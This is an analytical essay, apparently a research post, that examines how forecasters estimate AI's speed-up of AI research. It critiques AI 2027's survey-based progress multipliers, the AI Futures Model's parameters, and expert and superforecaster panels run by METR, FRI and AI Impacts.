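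How much these failures matter depends on how much of AI progress comes from work with a clear score. Anthropic argues that most of it does, because new ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and researchers spend the time between them testing incremental improvements. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportion at frontier companies.

Their test has other limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written what they were grading. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the original software caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

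Kirgis and colleagues also measured whether AI can replace a researcher on a project, not how much it helps a researcher. Someone with good judgement could have told the agent after five hours to go back and test the first idea properly, and the agent could still have saved them weeks of engineering.

### What nobody has measured

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies and outsiders could track. About half concern the oversight of AI research. Several of the others would help to estimate speed-ups:

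- Experiments could compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks.
- Software could record how researchers divide their time, which would show how much of the work AI has left unchanged.
- Companies could report what share of research spending goes on compute, and how much of that compute runs AI workers.
- Analysts could track how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of performance.

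The last of these comes closest to algorithmic progress, but it cannot show whether AI caused an improvement. Spending shares cannot show whether AI caused a change either. Chan and colleagues suggest that a rising compute share could be a sign of automation, but Whitfill and Wu found that labour's share was already shrinking between 2014 and 2024, when they assume AI did no research. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together.

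Companies have begun to publish some of this information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported on productivity, AI's role in development and the resources it uses, but has not proposed values at which it would limit automation.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI tools to researchers at a frontier company and measured how much research they produced. Such a study would test how much progress the added labour produces, which forecasters must assume when they rely on surveys and code counts. Experimenters could, for instance, give teams with and without the tools equal numbers of chips and compare how much each team improved training efficiency.

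An experiment that withheld AI from some teams would be hard to run. A company would have to slow those teams down, and its researchers might refuse to take part, as developers did when METR offered them $50 an hour. Those who agreed might be out of practice at working unaided, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Teams also share code and discoveries, so a team without AI would still benefit from its colleagues' use of it, which would shrink the difference between teams with and without AI.

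A company might be more willing to run a study in which some teams use its newest model and others keep the previous one, because nobody would have to work without AI. But the study would measure only the gain from one model to the next. That gain is smaller than the gain from having AI at all, so the company would need more teams to detect it.

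## How forecasters adjust survey answers

Surveys rarely ask about the exact quantity a forecast needs. A poll may cover safety researchers when the forecast is about a frontier company, or ask about a tenfold change in compute when the forecast needs a thirtyfold one. Forecasters therefore start from the median answer and adjust it, and the adjustments can matter more than the answers. The forecast that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025 is a good example because Kokotajlo and Lifland published nearly every step.

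### How AI 2027 reached a multiplier of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to estimate the progress multiplier for an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers. Their first survey-based estimate starts from the Slack poll of AI safety researchers, in which the median respondent expected to work at 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of their compute.

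| Step | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 | Slack poll, adjusted for frontier work |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 | The forecasters' own brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 52.5 | Survey of researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Copies of one AI share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 | A guess |

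To get the 7, the forecasters first lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, because frontier research needs more compute than most safety research. The 0.4 applies to a tenth of the normal compute, but people who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth for each hour of work. Extending the 0.4 to a thirtieth, the forecasters estimated 22 per cent of normal progress per hour. Thirty times 22 per cent is 6.6, or roughly 7.

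The survey's median answer was that a company made up only of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up only of its median researchers. The forecasters used the square root of that, 2.5, because they think a real company, with its mix of abilities, is already about halfway between the two on a log scale. The adjustment for lost diversity is 0.49, the midpoint of its range on a log scale, and it roughly halves the total.

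Their other estimate starts from Forethought's interviews with five current or former frontier employees, whose direct answers about overall AI progress had a log-mean of 5. They doubled this to get software progress alone, assuming software accounts for half of progress, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. The result is 25, or 24 in their simulation. Their two estimates were 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

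### How much the compute adjustment matters

The published figure of 22 per cent is an arithmetic error. The formula in the footnote gives 26 per cent, so the first factor should be 7.8. This correction makes little difference, but lowering 0.6 to 0.4 nearly halves the factor.

We can see this by writing the poll answer as an exponent. If research progress is proportional to compute raised to the power e, cutting compute to a tenth reduces progress to 10^(−e) of normal, and having everyone work 30 times as fast raises it to 30^(1−e) times normal. The next table uses four values of e and keeps the later steps unchanged.

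| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Exponent on compute | Progress if everyone works 30 times as fast | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (poll median) | 0.22 | 14.1 | 52 |
| 0.4 (adjusted for frontier work) | 0.40 | 7.8 | 28 |
| 0.37 (implied by the published 7) | 0.43 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.32 (square-root rule) | 0.50 | 5.5 | 20 |

The square-root rule is also a judgement, so the last row can't settle the matter. But the exponents imply different slowdowns when a team loses compute, which frontier researchers may have experienced. If a team lost four fifths of its compute, its research would go 2.2 times slower at an exponent of 0.5, 1.9 times slower at 0.4, and 1.4 times slower at 0.22.

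The polls give some support for lowering the 0.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the people who answered their Twitter poll did more compute-intensive work than the safety researchers on Slack. The Twitter respondents did expect to gain more from ten times the compute, perhaps nearly doubling their speed. If the exponent is the same in both directions, someone who would double their speed with ten times the compute would halve it with a tenth of the compute. Frontier work is probably even more compute-intensive, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess. But the polls don't show that it is better than 0.3 or 0.5, which would make the final multiplier 19 or 39 respectively.

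Keeping the exponent constant is a further assumption, and it does not fit the small gain that the Slack respondents expected from more compute. The CES function that fits both of their medians gives a factor of about 11 for thirtyfold speed, compared with 14 for the constant exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore have derived some of the reduction they made by judgement from the respondents' answers.

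Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagreed with each other about this factor. An AI doesn't sleep or take weekends off, so one that does each task 30 times as fast as a person might get through 60 or 100 times as much in a week. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 to account for this. Kokotajlo kept the 7, because extra hours are worth less than faster thinking and because he did not want to extrapolate from a question about a tenfold change to a sixtyfold or hundredfold one.

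The factor of 3 for extra workers came from a list of things they could do, not from a survey. They could watch experiments and stop the uninformative ones, think more about each design, analyse results more carefully, and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. The factor fits the rest of the calculation fairly well. An exponent of 0.4 on compute leaves 0.6 for faster labour, so if having 30 times as many people is equivalent to working √30 times as fast, the factor is (√30)^0.6 = 30^0.3, or about 2.8.

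### Two estimates that agree too easily

Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that their two estimates came out surprisingly close. This agreement is no evidence that the factor of 2.5 is right, because both estimates contain it. With a factor of 5, the estimates would have been about 52 and 48, and with 1.25 they would have been 13 and 12, so they would have agreed just as well.

The 2.5 may be too low. Suppose ability follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale), the best researcher is about one in a thousand, and a company's progress depends on its researchers' average ability. If the best researcher is 6.25 times as good as the median one, the average researcher is only 1.19 times as good as the median, because so few people are near the top. Raising everyone to the level of the best would then make progress 6.25/1.19 = 5.2 times as fast, about twice the forecast's figure.

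The figure of 2.5 is right only if an ordinary company already goes 2.5 times as fast as one full of median researchers. That may well be true, since the best people choose projects for everyone else, so the whole company benefits from their taste. The survey could have avoided the problem with a question about how much faster than now research would go if everyone were as good as the best researchers.

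Without the 2.5, the two estimates describe the same scenario, in which a company's existing staff each become 30 copies working 30 times as fast. The Slack poll and the brainstorming give 7 × 3 = 21, and the interviews give 5 × 2 = 10. The discount for lost diversity, which Kokotajlo and Lifland applied only to the poll-based estimate, closes this factor-of-two gap. They describe the discount as a wild guess, and give its lower end as 0.25 in one place and 0.28 in another.

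The discount for lost variety should apply to both estimates or neither. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine copies of every employee, so the imagined workforce was as varied as the real one. Replacing it with copies of a single excellent AI loses that variety, whichever survey the estimate starts from. The estimates are 26 and 12 with the discount, and 52 and 25 without it. Lifland's adjustment for working round the clock would widen the gap further, because Forethought's interviewers had already told people to take those hours into account.

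A twofold gap is unsurprising for estimates this uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals are 8 to 139 for the poll-based estimate and 5 to 112 for the interview-based one. If their errors are mostly independent, medians with such wide intervals should typically differ by about a factor of two. The forecast of 25 is still within the range the surveys support, but we can learn very little from the apparent convergence.

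Doubling the interview answers is also only approximate, since the exact conversion turns an answer of 5 into 9, not 10. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, the exact conversion gives 7, and the multiplier after the quality adjustment would be 17.5.

### The estimate they set aside

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated a separate factor for each way in which automated researchers would speed up research, and multiplied the factors together. They started with their factor of 5 for AI that automates only coding. They then multiplied by 1.5 to 3 each for allocating chips better, debugging designs and running smaller experiments, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They gave better research taste two factors, 2 to 8 for the quantity of thought and 1.5 to 5 for its quality. Finally, they applied a discount of 0.3 to 1 for shared blind spots.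 The product was 417.

They thought this estimate was too high and dropped it. Giving all three estimates equal weight on a log scale would have produced a forecast of 64 instead of 25. I think dropping it was defensible, because itemised speed-ups can count the same saved chip-hours more than once.

The factor of 5 for automated coding comes from the same method that produced the implausible 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the 417 is a reason to lower the factor for coding, but they reduced their calculated 5.8 only to 5. If the method overestimated both factors by the same proportion on a log scale, automated coding would make algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast. We don't know that it did, since the longer list has more room for overlap. But a forecaster who rejects a method for one milestone needs a reason to keep it for the previous one.

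These choices affect the dates more at some stages than at others. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast how many years people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time using a multiplier that rises smoothly between the two. They thought people would need 4 years to get from automated coding to an AI that matches the best researchers, unless the first automated coder already matched them. For the following stage, their median was 19 years of unaided work. The next table shows how long both stages would take with AI's help.

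| Multiplier for AI matching the best researchers | Time from automated coding to this AI | Time from this AI to a vastly better one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 25 | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 52 | 3.7 months | 1.7 months |

A fourfold change in the multiplier changes the length of the first stage by less than a factor of two, because much of that stage depends on the multiplier for automated coding. The length of the second stage is inversely proportional to the multiplier, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the vastly better AI speeds up progress ten times as much as the one before it. The factor of ten also comes from a survey. They define the vastly better AI as exceeding the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so they square the median answer for experiment selection, 3.25, to get 10.6.

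Their simulation leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which they list as a limitation. It used the single value 25, so the intervals of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112 did not affect the range of dates.

### From a survey median of 1.2 to a published 1.05

Estimates of the present speed-up should need less adjustment than estimates of a hypothetical one, but people argued about them for longer. The AI 2027 website gave a progress multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025 and 1.30 for December 2025. Soon after the launch, a reader objected online that the true figure was probably already closer to 2. The reader knew a former physicist who reported doing 2 to 10 times as much research with AI, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Others pointed out that heads of start-ups want to impress investors, and that people claimed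 tenfold gains from new ways of working long before AI.

Lifland replied that he and Kokotajlo had asked frontier researchers about their whole companies, and he listed the five answers, which had a median of 1.2. This answered the claim of 2 but raised another problem. Most of the answers dated from November 2024, and the website gave a lower figure, 1.05, for December 2024.

Lifland gave three reasons for the lower figure. First, people tend to forget how much smaller the gain in progress is than the gain in labour, as at least two respondents seem to have done. Second, the survey and the website used different baselines. Third, the forecasters gave weight to their own views because they had thought about the question for longer. He acknowledged, however, that the respondents had the advantage of doing frontier research.

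Under the square-root rule, the confusion between labour and progress cannot explain the whole difference. If all five people had reported a labour speed-up, the median of 1.2 would become √1.2, or 1.10. If only two had, the median would be between 1.10 and 1.20, depending on which two. The rest of the drop to 1.05 must come from a conversion that lowers the figures more, a different baseline, or heavy weight on the forecasters' own opinion.

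The survey, the website and the AI 2027 forecasts used different baselines. By Lifland's account, the survey compared current research with research without any AI released after 2022, while the website's baseline also included AI released in 2023. The definition behind the AI 2027 forecasts included AI released in 2024 as well, so the multiplier at the end of 2024 is 1 by definition. A corrected survey figure of 1.10 would be consistent with the website's 1.05 if the AI of 2023 made algorithmic progress 4 or 5 per cent faster. That is possible, but Lifland thought the AI of 2023 was not particularly useful.

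He preferred a recent baseline because people find it easier to compare the present with something they remember well. The reader thought most visitors to the website would assume the baseline was research using no AI at all, and suggested adding a label. The suggestion seems right to me even if the choice of baseline was sensible, because 1.05 means little without a stated baseline.

When the reader asked how 1.2 became 1.05, Lifland said he was not sure. His best guess was that he and his colleagues had estimated the website's figures mostly independently and then checked them loosely against the survey. He added that they had not spent much time on these early figures and had not meant them to be precise.

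#### When to correct by an exponent

The reader described the change from 1.2 to 1.05 as a 75 per cent reduction, since a gain of 20 per cent had become one of 5 per cent. Lifland said the right way to measure it was to solve

1.05^n = 1.2

which gives n = ln 1.2/ln 1.05, or about 3.7. This treats the 1.2 as a labour speed-up and asks how strongly progress responds to labour. An n of 3.7 corresponds to an output elasticity of 1/3.7 = 0.27, well below the 0.5 of the square-root rule.

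The two descriptions agree for an answer of 1.2 but diverge for larger ones. A labour speed-up of 4 becomes a progress multiplier of 1.45 if we apply the exponent, and 1.75 if we cut the gain by 75 per cent. The exponent is the better choice when respondents report labour speed-ups, because standard production functions use one to convert labour into progress.

The full conversion is less appropriate when respondents have already tried to estimate progress. Suppose someone believes that AI makes the company's researchers 1.3 times as productive. Under the square-root rule, the right answer about progress is 1.14, but this person adjusts too little and answers 1.2. We should then lower the answer to 1.14. Applying the full conversion to 1.2 would correct for the compute bottleneck a second time.

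The survey probably contained both kinds of respondent, so no single exponent could have been right for all five. Lifland said he would adjust less if the survey had asked people to explain how they got from labour to progress and had counted only those who understood the difference between the two.

The reader's strongest objection was that correcting the answers after seeing them might "cover up some important signal". If a repeat survey gave a higher median, forecasters who found it implausible could apply a larger correction and never change their forecast. The published figures show how easily this could happen. With a fixed exponent of 3.7, the website's 1.13 for April 2025 would correspond to a survey median of 1.58, and its 1.30 for December 2025 to a median of 2.7. But when the reader suggested in spring 2025 that a new survey would find at least 1.33, Lifland said that sounded about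 right. If the new median had been 1.33, the exponent linking it to 1.13 would have been 2.3 instead of 3.7.

A lower exponent could be justified, for instance if respondents came to understand the question better. But nobody could check whether it was, because the forecasters had not written down a rule. The reader proposed either choosing questions that need no correction or fixing the correction before collecting the answers. Fixing it in advance would take almost no effort, and the forecasters could still depart from the rule if they explained why.

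### Survey answers in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind AI 2027 with a single model of the path from present AI to superintelligence. AI 2027 multiplied survey answers together to get a speed-up for each milestone. The new model instead uses answers of this kind to set the parameters of equations, which generate the speed-up at every point along the path.

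In these equations, research effort is the product of research taste and experiment throughput (how much experimental work the company gets done). Throughput is a CES function of coding labour and experiment compute, with σ at about 0.87, so the two are mild complements. The forecasters fit this function using estimates of how research would go with more or less compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour. Their survey of 12 people helps set the spread of research taste among humans. To set the starting point, they also need a figure for how much AI already adds to coding labour.

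This arrangement makes the assumptions more consistent with one another. For example, a forecaster who thinks compute is a severe bottleneck has to accept smaller gains both from today's coding assistants and from full automation later. The uncertainty in the original answers remains. The 90 per cent interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times normal.

The effect of that interval depends on the amount of coding labour. The project's median estimate is that AI at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many coders working in parallel. The model takes roughly the square root of this figure to get the equivalent gain in speed, 1.34. The next table shows the throughput function's output for three ceilings, assuming that σ stays at 0.87 and AI does not affect research taste.

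| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Research effort now | Research effort if coding is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 3.9 |
| 201 | 1.18 | 8.8 |

A hundredfold disagreement about unlimited labour therefore hardly affects the estimate for the present. Conversely, even a perfect measurement of today's speed-up would leave a wide range of possible ceilings, which is more of a problem for forecasters. In the middle row, making coding 100 times as fast gives a multiplier of 3.9, somewhat below the 5 that AI 2027 used.

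The largest changes in the forecast came from changes to the model, not from new survey answers. With median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the older time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability.) About two of those five years come from giving AI assistance a smaller effect before it fully automates coding. Part of that delay comes from including diminishing returns, which the older model left out, and the rest comes from a different way of interpolating the speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder.

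AI 2027 assumed that the logarithm of the speed-up rose linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the speed-up starts at 1.05 and ends at 5, this rule puts it at 2.3 halfway along the logarithmic compute scale. The new model gives much lower intermediate values. The AI Futures Project attributes half of the difference to a bug in the old interpolation and half to an overly optimistic rule. The forecasters may therefore have argued over whether the present speed-up was 1.05 or 1.2 when the path from there to 5 mattered more.

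The date of full coding automation depends mainly on how AI time horizons grow and how long a horizon full automation requires. Survey-based parameters matter more afterwards, when the supply of coding labour is no longer the main limit. They include how much research slows with a tenth of the compute and how much top researchers' taste differs from the median researcher's. But the most influential parameter then is how quickly AI research taste improves as models get better. The forecasters estimated this from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other tasks.

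#### Adjusting the model's output

The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for full coding automation. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had similarly adjusted the old model, a version of which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, by setting his own median at 2030. By the end of 2025, he thought 2030 looked better.

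For the period after coding automation, he adjusted in the opposite direction, raising the model's 43 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence within three years to 60 per cent. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and the possibility that companies with abundant labour would shift to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo kept the model's median date for coding automation and widened the range on both sides. He mentioned private information, which nobody else can assess, that pointed towards somewhat earlier dates.

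Lifland's adjustments are much easier to evaluate than the change from 1.2 to 1.05, because the AI Futures Project published the results before and after them, and Lifland published a list of the adjustments he had considered. If superhuman coders arrive in 2029, we will be able to tell whether his judgement made the model's output more or less accurate.

In January 2026 the project corrected some of its charts, which moved its dates for superhuman coders slightly later and made the subsequent progress slightly slower. It also clarified how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027, and found that some of its documentation still gave the present coding-labour figure as 1.6 after a late change to 1.8. With a ceiling of 20, using 1.8 raises current research effort from 1.09 to 1.11 times what it would be without AI. None of these corrections reflected new survey evidence.

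Kokotajlo would like to rely less on time horizons and more on repeated measurements of how much AI helps with coding. If someone ran a high-quality study every six months, he could extrapolate the trend to the point where every engineer is ten times as productive. He would at least refit the model's parameters to that trend, and might rebuild the model around it. A bias that stayed the same from study to study would distort the trend less than it would distort a single estimate.

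### Using a survey as an upper bound

A forecaster can sometimes avoid choosing a correction by checking whether the conclusion would be the same with the uncorrected answer. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the fourfold productivity gain reported at Anthropic. If even a fourfold gain would not let AI progress sustain its own acceleration, they do not need to know how much too high the reported figure is.

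Their threshold comes from a feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort and so improve algorithms further. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.065 points. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least one per cent. A full point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent (1/0.065).

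A fourfold gain over the 16 points since February 2025 is only 9 per cent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop has probably been too weak to sustain an acceleration.

The bound is safer than it first appears, because it assumes that a gain in people's productivity raises research effort equally. Labour is only one input to research, so the true gain in effort should be smaller. Under the square-root rule, fourfold productivity doubles research effort, a gain of only 4 per cent per point.

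However, an upper bound guards only against overstated survey answers. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and most of the gain probably came in the later ones, as coding agents improved. If all of it came in the last eight, productivity rose by 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Converting productivity to research effort with the square-root rule brings this back to 9 per cent.

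The threshold could also be wrong. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The average gain of 4 per cent in research effort would still be below the threshold, but the gain of 9 per cent over the last eight points would exceed it.

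## Panels of AI experts and trained forecasters

Members of a forecasting panel estimate how likely a defined future event is, and the organisers can check the estimates once the outcome is known. Nobody can check most of the survey answers discussed so far, because no company has ever run with 900 times its labour. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 20 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while an 8 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if it doesn't and 0.85 if it does.

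Panel members can also make conditional forecasts, such as how likely AI progress is to speed up if AI first passes a certain test. A forecaster who gives the same probability with and without the condition would learn little from the test about whether progress will speed up.

### Threefold acceleration by 2029

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which organises panels of this kind. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters took part. METR invited the experts for their experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine-learning research. The superforecasters had finished in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or had been very accurate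 on the public site Good Judgment Open.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. METR defines the gain between two models as the extra compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, the total would be a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

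That threshold is demanding. If physical compute grows at its usual rate and software accounts for half of normal progress, the event requires a progress multiplier of 5, or a labour speed-up of 25 under the square-root rule. If software accounts for two thirds, the figures are 4 and 16. The timing is also tight, because if the first of the two years went at the normal pace, the second would have to go five times as fast. A forecaster who expects automated research to be extremely fast, but not until 2030, should therefore give the event a low probability.

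On the other hand, acceleration from causes other than AI labour would also count, such as a surge in spending on chips or a run of human discoveries. Both groups thought that a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that post-training (the further training a model gets after its initial training) was the part of AI development most likely to speed up.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
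|---|---|---|
| None | Median 20% | Median 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | Median 20.5% | Median 18% |
| AI exceeds human scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical than the experts |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. If AI succeeds, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but nearly all of the movement comes from the superforecasters. Their median probability of acceleration rises from 8 per cent to 18 per cent. A single forecaster who held both of those medians could give AI at most a 44 per cent chance of succeeding, because a higher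 chance would make the overall probability of acceleration exceed 8 per cent. A forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would have to think either that success was almost certain or that it hardly affected the chance of acceleration. But the medians of such small groups don't have to fit together like one person's beliefs, and METR warns that some are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

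Later accounts simplify these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the rise to 18 per cent but not that the experts' median hardly moved, which makes success on month-long projects look more informative than the experts found it. Cunningham and colleagues list the medians of 8 and 20 per cent among the best evidence for acceleration, although both imply that a threefold acceleration by 2029 is unlikely. They also cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the medians, since a system that arrived late in 2028 could do little to speed up progress over the preceding two years.

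### Would AI that can replace researchers speed up progress?

The participants' comments help explain why results on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that METR created, would hardly have changed their views. One participant thought AI was very likely to match the best human scores anyway. Another gave this at least a 50 per cent chance, partly because developers would train their models towards a known test, which can raise scores without broadening a model's skills. A third thought that novelty and open-ended planning mattered a lot for accelerating research, and that RE-Bench captured neither well. METR does not say which group each participant belonged to.

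The groups disagreed more about what would happen if AI could replace researchers altogether. METR's summary doesn't quote anyone's reasons, but different views about compute could produce this disagreement. With fixed experiment compute, equal weights and a σ of 0.7, research effort can rise at most fivefold, which is the rise needed for threefold acceleration when software accounts for half of progress. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling. Two people who agree that AI has replaced every researcher could therefore still disagree about threefold acceleration, with one thinking it nearly impossible and the other expecting it within months.

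Another possible reason for doubt is that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Extra AI researchers would not necessarily shorten that wait.

Participants also seem to have had different events in mind. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR found other signs that people had interpreted its definitions differently, despite the effort it put into them. Scoring the forecasts would also require judgement, because the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide whether two models are equally capable.

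The pilot also covered possible consequences for society, including a global catastrophe on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap did not close even when they assumed that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold.

### A larger panel on AI research

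FRI launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The experts and a group of superforecasters answer the same questions roughly once a month. FRI devoted its November and December 2025 round to AI research and development, to learn whether people expected AI-driven improvements in AI to cause an explosion in capabilities.

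The main results of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are mostly about things that automation might affect. The median expert expected market value per employee at leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the share of junior recruits at large technology companies to stay near 7 per cent until 2040. The median forecast was that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow by about 17 per cent a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

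These forecasts imply gradual change. Someone who expected AI to replace most researchers before 2030 would probably have predicted a larger rise in value per employee. But investors can bid up a company's value without any change in its research, and some panel members attributed the high valuations to a bubble. None of these forecasts includes a progress multiplier.

The panel also forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts' forecasts varied, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

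The result comes from a small set of problems. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 was scored on those from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader who commented on FRI's post, there were 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved 5. The same reader said that when FRI asked the question, the best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. On a set of 15, the forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems. Solving 5 of 15 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 62 per cent for a model's true success rate. FRI also says that the final result will be at least 33 per cent even if models do worse on later sets, so one favourable set is enough to beat the forecast. The experts were still too low on the question they answered, but their miss is weaker evidence of AI's underlying ability than the two percentages suggest.

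*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers the panel's April and May 2026 round, in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. That change concerns AI's effects in general, so it doesn't show whether they had also raised their estimates of how much AI would speed up research.

### How wording changes forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at major AI conferences four times since 2016. It does not select people for their forecasting record, and most of its questions are about events too far off for the answers to be scored. But it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so any large difference between the answers to each version must come from the wording.

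AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents name the year by which a milestone has, for instance, a 50 per cent chance of happening. In the fixed-years version, they are given a year and estimate the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, so the project keeps asking every version. It also thinks the predictions vary so widely that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined estimate could still be good.

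Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of milestone. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The gap is puzzling because machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. The 1,580 respondents probably included too few frontier researchers, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

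AI Impacts also asks respondents how likely it is that an argument for rapid acceleration is broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 41 to 60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the median respondent in all three years gave only a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of AI outperforming people at every task. The two answers are compatible, because the argument can be broadly correct even if explosive progress is unlikely within two years. Still, a forecaster who anchors on the first answer starts from a probability more than twice as high as one who anchors on the second.

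Over the same period, researchers' median date for AI that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2047, but their view of what would follow stayed the same. Progress in AI since 2016 gave them evidence about when such AI would arrive, but very little about its effects.

LEAP members predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to then. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that FRI wrongly presented these answers as the probability of rapid progress. A member who was sure that 30 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 70 per cent "moderate" would answer 30 per cent, but would see no chance of most of the panel choosing "rapid". A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* says that FRI agreed to correct a related mistake in its description of these figures.

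### What past accuracy shows

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked forecasts that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made in 2022. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions with known answers by then, including those on climate and other risks.

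More recent benchmark forecasts have been more accurate. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted 2025 results for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts were about right on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Based on the few dozen explanations that people left, Epoch AI suspects that many failed to extrapolate the existing trend and expected companies to be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores.

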